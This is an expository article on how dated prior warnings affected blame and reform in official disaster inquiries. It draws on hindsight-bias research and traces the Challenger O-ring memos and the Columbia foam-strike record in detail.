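# How documented prior warnings shaped blame and reform in official disaster inquiries

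## What an inquiry does with a warning it finds on record

After a large disaster, a government, parliament or regulator usually sets up an official inquiry to establish what happened and, in most cases, to recommend changes. The investigators often find that someone had described the danger in writing beforehand. Engineers had written memos about the space shuttle's booster seals before Challenger broke up in 1986. The company that ran the Fukushima nuclear plant had held a calculation of a very high tsunami for about three years before one flooded its reactors in 2011. This section examines what such a document changes once investigators have found it.

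A documented prior warning is a dated record, made before the disaster, that names the danger and was sent to or filed with a person or office able to act. A private worry does not count, because nobody else could respond to it. Neither does a witness's memory of having been worried, even if it is honest.

Such a warning can affect blame, meaning a finding or sanction that holds a person, an organisation or a system responsible. It can also affect reform, meaning a lasting change in design, rules, institutions or law, not just a recommendation for one. The two do not always go together. Within seven weeks of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, a presidential commission found the two American commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, guilty of dereliction of duty. In 1946 a joint committee of Congress, which had access to far more of the intelligence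 record, attributed their failures to errors of judgment instead. Congress reorganised the armed forces and created the CIA in 1947, the year after this milder verdict.

### The bodies that read the documents

Inquiries treat warnings differently partly because different kinds of body conduct them. Six kinds appear in the cases from Challenger onward, and they look for different things in a memo.

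| Body | Aim | Power to obtain papers | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential or other national commission | Causes and recommendations | Whatever the founding order or statute grants | None fixed; members agree on findings |
| Accident board | Cause, so as to prevent a repeat | Wreckage, records and interviews, under its charter or statute | None fixed; often "probable cause" |
| Parliamentary commission | An account to the legislature and the public | Powers in its founding law, sometimes backed by parliament's own | None fixed |
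| Congressional committee | Oversight and new law | Subpoena, with contempt proceedings behind it | None fixed; a majority adopts the report |
| Criminal court | Guilt of named defendants | Prosecutors' search warrants and compulsory orders | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Civil court | Liability and compensation | Disclosure between the parties, very broad in the United States | More likely than not in the United States; a "high degree of probability" in Japan |

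An inquiry can only weigh a warning that reaches it, so in practice the power to obtain documents comes first. President Reagan's order creating the Challenger commission (Reagan Library, 1986) gave it 120 days to establish the probable cause and recommend action. The order required federal agencies to supply information but contained no subpoena clause. The White House spokesman said Reagan would grant subpoena power if the commission needed it, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Reagan Names 12 for Shuttle Probe*. The chairman, William Rogers, told reporters that the inquiry was not adversarial towards NASA.

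The Rogers Commission oversaw NASA's investigation of the Challenger accident for about a week, then began its own after learning of earlier warnings. According to its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, members learned in a closed session on 10 February 1986 that the booster joint had a troubled history and that the contractor had at first recommended against the launch. They questioned the participants four days later. On 15 February Rogers announced that the decision process "may have been flawed" and that he had asked NASA to keep the people involved in it off the agency's investigating teams. The commission's own investigation eventually took in almost 6,300 documents and more than 122,000 pages.

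*Public Law 107-306* (2002) gave the commission on the September 11 attacks the power to issue subpoenas. A subpoena required either the agreement of the chairman and vice chairman or the votes of six of the ten members, and a federal court could punish refusal as contempt. No party could hold more than five seats, so no party could reach six votes alone. The commission at first relied on ordinary requests. It then learned from interviews that the Federal Aviation Administration, which had claimed to have handed over everything, still held tapes, statements and reports. A news report on OODA Loop recounts that the commissioners voted for a subpoena and reconsidered their reliance on requests in general. Congress has since given any future commission on a human space flight accident the power to subpoena documents, under the U.S. Code's *Powers of Commission*.

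An inquiry's aim matters as much as its access to evidence. The 9/11 Commission reviewed more than 2.5 million pages, but wrote in the *Preface* to its report that it had not set out to assign individual blame. Aviation is stricter. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an accident investigation, and US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of suits for damages. The reasoning is that people talk more freely to an investigator who is not building a case against them.

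A court has less freedom than a commission in how it uses a warning, because it must decide about a particular defendant. In negligence cases, the argument is usually about foreseeability, meaning whether a person in the defendant's position could and should have expected the harm. A commission can cite a memo to show that an organisation had the knowledge somewhere in its files, but a prosecutor has to show that the defendant had that knowledge, or should have had it, and that it was solid enough to demand action. A commission could therefore condemn a company on the basis of a document and a criminal court could acquit the company's managers on the same document, without contradiction.

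### Hindsight bias

All of these readers know what happened next, which makes them prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable once its outcome is known. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, contains the classic measurements of this bias.

In his first experiment, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without being told the result. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. For three of those groups the sentence was false. Students who were not told the result put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those told that the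 British had won put it at 57.2%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students told that the Gurkhas had won.

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and several classes. In all 24, people rated an outcome as more probable when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told roughly doubled the odds they gave the outcome, and the effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed less likely.

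A second result from this experiment may matter more to anyone reading old memos. Fischhoff also asked the students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each statement in the passage was to the outcome. In one class, students who did not know the ending rated the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 4.28. Students told of a British victory rated it at 5.78, and those told of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11. So knowing the outcome changes which evidence looks important, as well as how probable the outcome looks.

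In Fischhoff's second experiment, telling people to ignore an outcome did not measurably reduce its influence. He told 80 students the result and asked them to answer as they would have without it. Knowing the result still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points, statistically no different from the 10.8 points among people who were not given this instruction. In the third experiment, which comes closest to an inquiry's task, he asked 94 students to estimate how other students had answered without knowing the outcome. Those who had been told a result credited the other students with 8.7 points more foresight than did those who had not.

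These figures may not carry over to inquiries, because the subjects were students who read a short text, while commissioners have subpoenas and months of testimony. Fischhoff also allowed that some revision after the event can be legitimate learning. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues with 890 participants and a moderate effect, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Psychologists have found the bias in hundreds of other studies, including studies of medical diagnosis and labour disputes, so it would be rash to dismiss it. But the original numbers are better treated as evidence of the bias's direction than as a fixed amount to subtract from an inquiry's findings. Even in 1975 the shift was moderate, and only 2.1% of the students who knew an outcome called it certain.

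A dated document partly protects an inquiry from the effects of hindsight. Fischhoff and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. Participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. Investigators have good reason to prefer a memo written at the time to testimony, because its wording doesn't change as memories do, although the weight readers give it can still change later.

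Hindsight bias also affects reform. If a disaster seems predictable in retrospect, the obvious remedy is to replace the people who missed it, and the procedures that left them uncertain stay the same. Fischhoff thought it unfair and self-defeating to punish people for errors in a fallible system without also improving the system. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the experiments, describes the extreme case as one in which people see no surprises in the past and then meet many in the future.

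### Signal, noise and slow accumulation

Fischhoff later wrote in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Roberta Wohlstetter's history *Pearl Harbor* (1962) had strongly influenced him. Wohlstetter sorted the intelligence available to American officials in 1941 into signals, the few pieces of information that pointed to the attack, and noise, the many that pointed elsewhere or to nothing. The signals were scattered over several agencies, secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed them, and bureaucratic routine slowed others. Plenty of competing evidence pointed to a Japanese move south or into Siberia.

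On 27 November 1941 the Navy Department sent Kimmel a dispatch labelled a "war warning". It listed the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and Borneo as likely targets, but not Hawaii. Whether he "had been warned" depends on whether a warning of war counts as a warning of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Wohlstetter concluded that no technique would remove the uncertainty and that defences had to work despite it. In *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its report, the 9/11 Commission quoted her remark that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear". The commissioners then set themselves the test of asking whether insights that seemed apparent to them would have been meaningful at the time, given what people could reasonably have known or done. The test is sensible, but Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that it is much harder to apply than to state.

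The British sociologist Barry Turner took a less forgiving view. For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he studied official inquiry reports on British accidents and found that most of the disasters had what he called an incubation period. During this period, which often lasted years, events accumulated that contradicted accepted beliefs about a hazard, but people failed to notice them or explained them away. Managers focused on another, better-defined problem, or dismissed complaints because they came from outsiders.

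In 1966, a tip of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in Aberfan, Wales, and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. A local council engineer had written to the National Coal Board in 1963 about the danger from slurry tipped behind the school. The tribunal of inquiry blamed the Board, and Parliament passed a law on the safety of tips in 1969.

If Turner is right, many disasters were not cases of one faint signal lost in noise. The warning at Aberfan concerned a particular tip above a particular school, and it went to the tip's owner. But Turner worked from inquiry reports, whose writers all knew the outcome, and a writer who knows the outcome will find warnings that point to it. Dated documents can help show which account fits a given disaster. If papers sent to the same office raised the same danger repeatedly over several years, noise is a weak excuse for missing it. Wohlstetter's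 account fits much better when the warning was a single paper among thousands, about a danger that nobody raised again.

### Preventable, or a lucky guess?

All the cases involve a dispute about what a warning on file proves. Some take it as proof that the disaster was preventable, because someone saw it coming and told a person who had the means to stop it but didn't decide to. Others think it proves only that someone guessed right. Suppose an office receives a thousand equally well-supported warnings a year and one comes true. An investigator who opens the file afterwards sees a correct warning, but the official received it as one of a thousand and might have been unable to act on them all.

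The document alone cannot settle this. It does establish that the danger was thinkable and that a given person had been told, which disposes of the defence that nobody could have imagined it. It does not establish that the danger looked probable at the time, or that the remedy its author wanted would have worked. For that an inquiry also needs the warnings that came to nothing, and it seldom goes looking for them. The answer therefore has to come case by case, from the same few questions:

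- What did the warning say? A named mechanism with test data behind it is harder to set aside than a general fear.
- Who received it, and could that person have acted?
- What did it ask for: a halt, a repair, more study, or nothing in particular?
- What did the recipients do, and what reasons did they give at the time?
- How did the inquiry use the document: as proof of what an individual knew, or as a symptom of how the organisation worked?
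- What followed, in blame and, separately, in reform?

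## Challenger, 1986: the O-ring memos

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission traced the loss to a failed seal between the two lower segments of the right-hand booster rocket. Engineers had been writing to their managers about that type of seal since 1977.

### The joint

Each booster was a steel tube packed with solid fuel. Morton Thiokol, the contractor, shipped it by rail from Utah in segments, and crews in Florida stacked the segments at field joints, where the rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the rim of the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran round the joint to hold in the burning gas, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. At ignition, the gas pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it within a fraction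 of a second, with the secondary ring as a backup.

Thiokol expected pressure to tighten the joint, but in a 1977 test, when engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a running motor, the metal bent and widened the gap. This effect, known as joint rotation, could lift the secondary ring, the joint's backup, off the metal. Cold made the problem worse because cold rubber is stiffer and slower to follow moving metal.

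### Eight years of paper

The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the boosters for NASA, and some of its engineers objected at once. In September 1977 Glenn Eudy, Marshall's chief engineer for the rocket motor, wrote to the director of its propulsion laboratory that he preferred to correct the design and asked for a review by more senior managers. Leon Ray, another Marshall engineer, reported in October that leaving the joint unchanged was unacceptable. Ray then drafted two memos to Eudy, which his branch chief, John Miller, signed. The first, in January 1978, warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The second, in January 1979, called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable" and was copied to George Hardy, who ran the booster project. The Rogers Commission found no reply from Eudy to Miller, and Thiokol apparently never received either memo.

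Ray and Miller identified a failure mechanism and had test data to support it. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in Marshall's official history, they wanted a redesigned joint on hardware built for later missions but did not recommend grounding the existing motors. Their managers had some grounds for disagreeing with them. Thiokol had fired complete motors on the ground without a leak, and it knew more about solid rockets than Marshall, whose specialists had mostly worked on liquid-fuelled ones.

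By 1982 further tests had convinced Marshall's managers that Ray was right about the backup ring. On 17 December they changed the joint's rating on the list of critical parts from Criticality 1R, where the R stood for redundancy, to Criticality 1. The new rating meant that a single failure could cause "loss of mission, vehicle and crew". NASA required fail-safe systems, so the shuttle needed a waiver to keep flying. Managers at NASA headquarters and at the Johnson Space Center in Houston, which ran the shuttle programme, approved one in March 1983.

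Programme managers do not seem to have taken the new rating at face value. Glynn Lunney, then programme manager in Houston, told the commission he had assumed the backup would work except when a joint's dimensions combined unfavourably. Michael Weeks, who signed for headquarters, recalled that people in the programme thought the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had". Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as 1R long after the change.

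The design allowed for no O-ring erosion, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held pressure. Because of that margin, managers up to headquarters agreed to fly with some erosion. NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, asked in April 1984 for a formal review of the joints, but Thiokol and Marshall did not complete their response until August 1985.

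In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint, where the rocket's nozzle meets its case, from a flight two months earlier. The primary O-ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the gas had also eroded the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, Hardy's successor as booster project manager, responded in July by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint remained in force until engineers had either resolved the problem or shown good reason to think it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. He reasoned that the putty had hidden a bad seal during a low-pressure leak check, and that a higher-pressure check would expose one.

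The constraint covered only the nozzle joints, not the field joint that failed and destroyed Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pressed Mulloy on this, arguing that if the erosion calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, the same kind of calculation for the field joint should have been suspect too. Neither Jesse Moore, who headed space flight at headquarters, nor Arnold Aldrich, by then the programme manager in Houston, knew about the constraint or the waivers. Five days before the launch, staff at Marshall recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that this was a mistake.

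### The Cook and Boisjoly memos

Two memos from July 1985 later became the best-known documents in the case. Richard Cook, a budget analyst at NASA headquarters, wrote the first on 23 July to Michael Mann, a superior in the comptroller's office. Cook was not an engineer, but engineers at headquarters had told him that damage to the seals threatened both flight safety and the budget, and that a seal failure during launch would be catastrophic. He passed this on and asked that NASA base its next budget on a reliable judgement of what was causing the damage and how much a repair would cost. *The Challenger Accident* confirms that headquarters budget officials discussed the motor problem in connection with the 1987 budget, but they had no authority over launches.

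Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, wrote the other memo on 31 July to Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering. His department manager countersigned it, and Boisjoly sent copies to four colleagues, including Allan McDonald, who directed the rocket motor project. Boisjoly wrote that if the nozzle failure were repeated in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "loss of human life". The website Letters of Note has a transcript.

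Boisjoly asked for an official, full-time team to fix the joint. He didn't ask for flights to stop or mention cold. Lund announced a task force on 20 August, but it had only five full-time engineers in a company of 2,500. On 1 October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report to McDonald with the word "HELP!" and complained that the task force was "constantly being delayed by every possible means". Boisjoly protested again three days later. Marshall officials said afterwards that they had seen none of these memos.

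On 19 August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters in Washington a detailed history of the damage. They described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical" and recommended faster work on a repair. They also concluded that it was safe to keep flying if every joint passed its leak check.

The presenters left out a new test of how well the rubber sprang back. Thiokol had squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then drawn the plates apart at about the speed of an opening joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol had sent these results to Marshall ten days before the briefing.

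### The teleconference

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. At 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a conference call, for which Thiokol had faxed charts. Lund presented the engineers' conclusion that NASA should not launch until the O-rings were at 53°F or above, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The charts were the first document in the series to recommend against a launch, and their recipients had the power to delay one.

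Mulloy did not accept the reasoning. He argued that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature and that inventing one on the eve of a launch might ground the shuttle until April. Hardy, by now deputy director of engineering at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four vice presidents made the final decision. One of them, Joe Kilminster, read out a recommendation to launch and faxed a signed copy. Lund later testified that he had slipped into trying to prove the motor would fail, whereas every earlier review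 had required Thiokol to show that it would work. Mason thought Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him.

McDonald, who was in Florida, kept arguing with the Marshall managers there. He told them that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the motor's tested range.

At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Aldrich. They discussed ice on the pad and the ships that would recover the boosters, but not the O-rings. Mulloy later argued that Marshall had settled the matter at its own level and that no launch rule required him to pass it on.

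### The temperature data

Much of the argument that night was about two flights. In January 1985, with the joints at 53°F, hot gas had blown past the primary rings and left coal-black soot. In October 1985, gas had also blown past a ring at 75°F. Marshall's managers concluded that temperature could not explain the leaks. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had looked much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when they asked him to.

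If the participants had listed every flight with damage to a field joint, they would have seen no obvious temperature pattern. The Rogers Commission gives the temperatures of all seven flights as 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Damage occurred at the cold end, in the middle and at the warm end of that range, which was Marshall's point.

The list leaves out the flights that came back clean. The commission added them, and the same seven cases looked quite different.

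| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 | 15% |

Every undamaged flight was a warm one. Of the 19 warm flights whose boosters were inspected, 3 had damage. A twentieth is excluded because its boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would have been about 1 in 250.

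A change in leak testing may explain part of this pattern, but not all of it. In early 1984 NASA doubled the pressure of the field-joint leak check, which could blow holes in the putty and expose the rings to hot gas. All four cold flights came after that change. But even among the flights after the change, the commission's flight-by-flight table shows damage on all four cold flights and on two of the 11 warm ones.

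The nozzle joints help explain why the engineers failed to make this case. When damage to those joints is included, 10 of the 19 inspected warm flights had some kind of O-ring trouble, and the contrast with the cold flights shrinks. That evening, Thiokol and Marshall pooled data from the two kinds of joint and gave equal weight to ground tests in which workers had packed the putty differently. *The Challenger Accident* concludes that Thiokol's engineers were right about the cold, but that Marshall's managers were correct that the engineers had not demonstrated it.

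All the numbers in the table existed before the launch, but hindsight bias still plays a part, because a reader who knows that a field joint failed also knows which joints to count. The table also shows only that damage was very likely in the cold. All four cold flights had landed safely, and none came near the 29°F forecast for the launch. The best argument for waiting was that nobody had any flight experience at such a temperature, which was more or less the argument on Lund's chart.

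### How the memos changed the inquiry

The *New York Times* published Cook's memo on 9 February 1986, twelve days after the accident. At the commission's closed session the next day, McDonald spoke up from among the onlookers about Thiokol's first recommendation. Boisjoly gave the commission his own memo. He, McDonald, Mulloy and the other main participants testified at further hearings from 25 to 27 February.

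Film of the launch showed black smoke puffing from the faulty joint in the first moments, and salvage crews raised the wreckage from the sea floor, so investigators would have found the fault without these papers. The papers were evidence that people had known about the weakness. As a result, the commission's report has a chapter on the physical cause, another on the decision to launch, and a third on the joint's history, starting with Thiokol's contract in 1973.

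### Three readings of the same papers

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision process. It held that the people who approved the launch did not know about the recent O-ring trouble or the engineers' opposition, and would probably have waited if they had. The evidence that they did not know is strong for the final night, because Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not heard of Thiokol's objections. The Commission criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them, and it concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer".

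The explanation is weaker for the years before the launch. Headquarters had approved the 1983 waiver, accepted erosion in 1984 and attended the August 1985 briefing, which the commission found detailed enough "to require corrective action prior to the next flight". That finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that senior officials did not know about the problem. Aldrich complained in his testimony that Marshall and headquarters had dealt with each other directly and left out his office in Houston. This explains why he did not know, but not why headquarters failed to act.

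In its October 1986 report, *Investigation of the Challenger Accident*, the House Committee on Science and Technology agreed with the Rogers Commission that the joint had failed but disputed that poor communication was the underlying problem. It found that information about the joint's flaws had been widely available at every level of shuttle management, and that the real failure was poor technical judgement over several years by senior people at NASA and its contractors.

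Much of the paper trail supports the committee's diagnosis of "poor technical judgement". Mulloy did not extend the launch constraint to the field joint, even after a nozzle ring had eroded well past the calculated limit. Nobody plotted damage against temperature. Thiokol's computer model of erosion relied on tests and flights that had never ended in disaster, so it could hardly have predicted one. Congressional investigators also found that Thiokol's contract gave it no incentive to spend money on faults that seemed unlikely to cause a mission to fail. But the diagnosis does not fit Ray and Miller at Marshall, who had correctly identified the mechanism in 1978, and it doesn't explain why their view did not prevail there.

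In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the managers' decisions to what she called the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a known departure from the design because nothing has yet gone wrong. In her account, the managers followed NASA's procedures rather than gambling with lives or breaking rules to keep to a schedule. At each review, they judged the latest damage against what they had already accepted.

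The documents from 1981 to 1985 fit this closely. The standard for a good flight went from no erosion, to erosion below a calculated limit, to erosion "within the data base" of earlier flights. By December 1985 Mulloy could report no anomalies from a flight on which gas had eroded the primary rings of both nozzle joints. The physicist Richard Feynman, a commissioner, had already compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next pull of the trigger seem safer.

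Vaughan's claim that no rule was broken is weaker. Waivers were a legitimate procedure, and Mulloy had an arguable case that the teleconference was Marshall's business. But NASA's problem-reporting system required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme office in Houston, and the Rogers Commission found that it had not. Vaughan's theory also explains the final night less well than the years before it, because by then the engineers had stopped treating the risk as normal and said so.

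Vaughan's explanation accounts for most of the record, but the commission's is needed for the last twelve hours or so before launch. The explanation matters for reform. If information failed to reach decision-makers, an agency can add reporting lines, and if managers judged badly, it can replace them. The normalization of deviance that Vaughan describes is harder to prevent with rules, because the people involved believe they are being careful.

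### Posts, careers and repairs

No one faced criminal charges. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, retired in 1986, as did Hardy and Mulloy. Reinartz moved to another post. At Thiokol, Mason took early retirement, and Lund and Kilminster moved to other jobs. The company gave up $10 million in fees in 1987 without accepting legal liability.

Thiokol also cut back the duties of McDonald and Boisjoly after they testified. Commissioners publicly objected, and the company restored McDonald and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly went on leave and never returned. According to Letters of Note, resentful colleagues shunned him until he had to leave. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility in 1988.

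The new joint had a metal lip to stop the gap from opening, a third O-ring, bonded insulation in place of the putty, and heaters. A subcontractor had proposed the lip by 1982 for a lighter booster case, and Marshall had ordered 72 steel segments with the feature in July 1985, the same month as Cook's and Boisjoly's memos. Thiokol and Marshall had planned to introduce it over 27 months while the shuttle kept flying. They had scheduled a ground firing of a motor with the lip for 13 February 1986, sixteen days after Challenger was lost.

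NASA created a headquarters office for safety, reliability and quality assurance in July 1986, on the commission's recommendation. Its head reported directly to the agency's administrator, so safety concerns no longer had to go through the managers responsible for the launch schedule. The shuttle returned to flight on 29 September 1988, after 32 months on the ground. The loss of Columbia in 2003 called the new reporting arrangement into question.

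## Columbia, 2003: foam strikes and the lessons of Challenger

The headquarters safety office that NASA created after the Challenger accident had existed for more than sixteen years when the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, 16 minutes before it was due to land. All seven people aboard died. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere sixteen days later, hot air entered the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure.

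NASA set up the board within two hours of losing contact, under procedures it had adopted after Challenger. The 13 members and their staff spent nearly seven months investigating why NASA had kept flying with a known fault and why managers had set aside their engineers' worries just before the loss. The Rogers Commission had faced much the same questions about Challenger. The board found warnings in the record of earlier flights, in the engineers' messages while Columbia was in orbit, and in the reports of previous inquiries.

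### The foam record

The tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen. Foam insulation kept ice from forming on it, because ice could have broken off and hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. But pieces of the foam itself fell off, which the design rules forbade. Parts of the orbiter's heat shield were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. After the first shuttle flight, in April 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 of Columbia's tiles.

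In 1986, Arnold Aldrich, then the shuttle programme manager, told the Rogers Commission that pieces of foam up to a foot long had struck an orbiter's underside. He cited the case as an example of how well the programme managed risk.

Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand that covered part of the forward attachment between the orbiter and the tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified seven occasions when the ramp lost foam.

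| Launch | Foam lost from the ramp | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Repaired the orbiter; closed the problem without addressing the cause |
| January 1990 | Part of a hole up to 28 inches across | Blamed trapped gas; made vent holes in nearby foam |
| June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | One office accepted the risk; another called it no safety issue |
| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | None; nobody noticed |
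| March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | None; nobody noticed |
| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Asked for a study, and kept flying |
| January 2003 | The piece that hit Columbia's wing | |

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked for a series of increasingly worried memos about foam, like those the booster engineers wrote before Challenger, and found none. But NASA did have documents describing the danger. In 1990 two risk analysts, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck, estimated the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, and attributed about 40% of that risk to debris. Two years after they finished, NASA wrote to tell them how important their work was. During Columbia's flight, Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle systems integration in Houston, told a colleague by email that every programme review of debris had concluded that a catastrophe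 could not be ruled out.

Neither document would have alarmed a busy manager. The 1990 estimate implies that debris would destroy a shuttle about once in 2,500 flights, and it concerned the tiles, whereas the foam that destroyed Columbia hit a carbon panel on the wing's front edge. A statement that catastrophe cannot be ruled out also gives a manager no specific action to take.

### The decision to keep flying

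In October 2002, foam from the ramp broke off during flight STS-112 and dented one of the booster rockets. This gave NASA its last chance to deal with the ramp before Columbia's launch. NASA had classed every earlier ramp loss that it noticed as an "in-flight anomaly", which required engineers to resolve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. Photo analysts recommended the same classification this time. Instead, a committee chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, told the tank project to find the cause and report by 5 December, although the next launch was planned for 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight.

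At a readiness review on 31 October, the tank project's manager argued for flying. He claimed that the ramp's design had not changed, which was wrong. He also claimed that the risk was no higher than before, but this did not show that the risk was low. Headquarters safety staff put the chance of avoiding another ramp loss at 99%. They reached this figure by omitting the early losses, counting flights without usable photographs as flights without losses, and including the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam.

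The board counted foam losses on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. That figure partly reflects hindsight, because it includes the foam loss on Columbia's final flight and two others that nobody had spotted before the accident. Without those three, the record still showed four losses in about 70 photographed flights, or nearly 6%.

Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, questioned the tank project's argument at the October review. The participants agreed to call foam an "accepted risk" rather than "not a safety-of-flight issue", and cleared the launch. Because STS-112's foam loss had never been classed as an anomaly, the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at Columbia's readiness review, and nobody did. Linda Ham, a senior manager, reread the October review's charts while Columbia was in orbit and told Dittemore by email that the "rationale was lousy then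 and still is", though neither had challenged it at the October meeting.

The board treated this history as evidence of how NASA habitually made decisions. It tried to see each foam strike as managers had seen it. It rejected Richard Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette as possible only in hindsight, because a person who plays roulette knows that death may be imminent. This was fairer than most inquiries are. Even so, the board called the October strike a "strong signal" that engineers had ignored, and admitted that it was judging in retrospect.

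### Sixteen days in orbit

Photo analysts spotted the strike on 17 January, the day after launch. They had never seen such a large piece of foam hit an orbiter so late in the ascent, and none of their cameras showed the damage clearly. Their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center, whether the military could photograph Columbia in orbit. On 21 January Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, asked Austin the same question.

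The third request came that afternoon from the engineers assigned to assess the damage. They chose Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, to pursue it. He emailed Paul Shack, an engineering manager in Houston: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He explained that without better pictures, the team's answers might range from acceptable to "horrible". Because he had gone through his own department instead of the managers running the mission, those managers took the request for an engineer's wish rather than an operational need.

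By the next morning Hale and Austin had each contacted Defense Department officials. Ham, who chaired the mission management team, tried to find out who had a "requirement" for pictures. The managers she asked said they had none, and she never asked the engineers studying the strike. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes the Columbia Accident Investigation Board obtained, Ham said nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. Nobody had checked whether that was true. No one in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could see.

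The engineers thought that the managers had turned down their particular request for pictures. One of their leaders had heard that they would need to show a "mandatory need", a term nobody could define for them. They were expected to show that the damage was serious before they could get the pictures they needed to find out whether it was.

Later on 22 January, Rocha wrote the email that became the best-known document of the case. He called the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and warned of "potentially grave hazards". He also mentioned the NASA posters that told employees to speak up if something was not safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but did not send it. He told the board he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command.

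Rocha's unsent email is good evidence of what he thought and of what discouraged him from saying it. His milder message to Shack is the documented prior warning, because it reached a manager in time for a response.

Rocha's later messages complicate the story of an engineer whom managers ignored. On 23 January a Mission Control official offered to seek the pictures through her own channels, but he declined because he expected the programme's managers to refuse again. Three days later he reported to several managers that the last part of the analysis had found no safety-of-flight issue. On 27 January he and other engineers in Houston told a manager that they agreed with this conclusion, although most still wanted the pictures.

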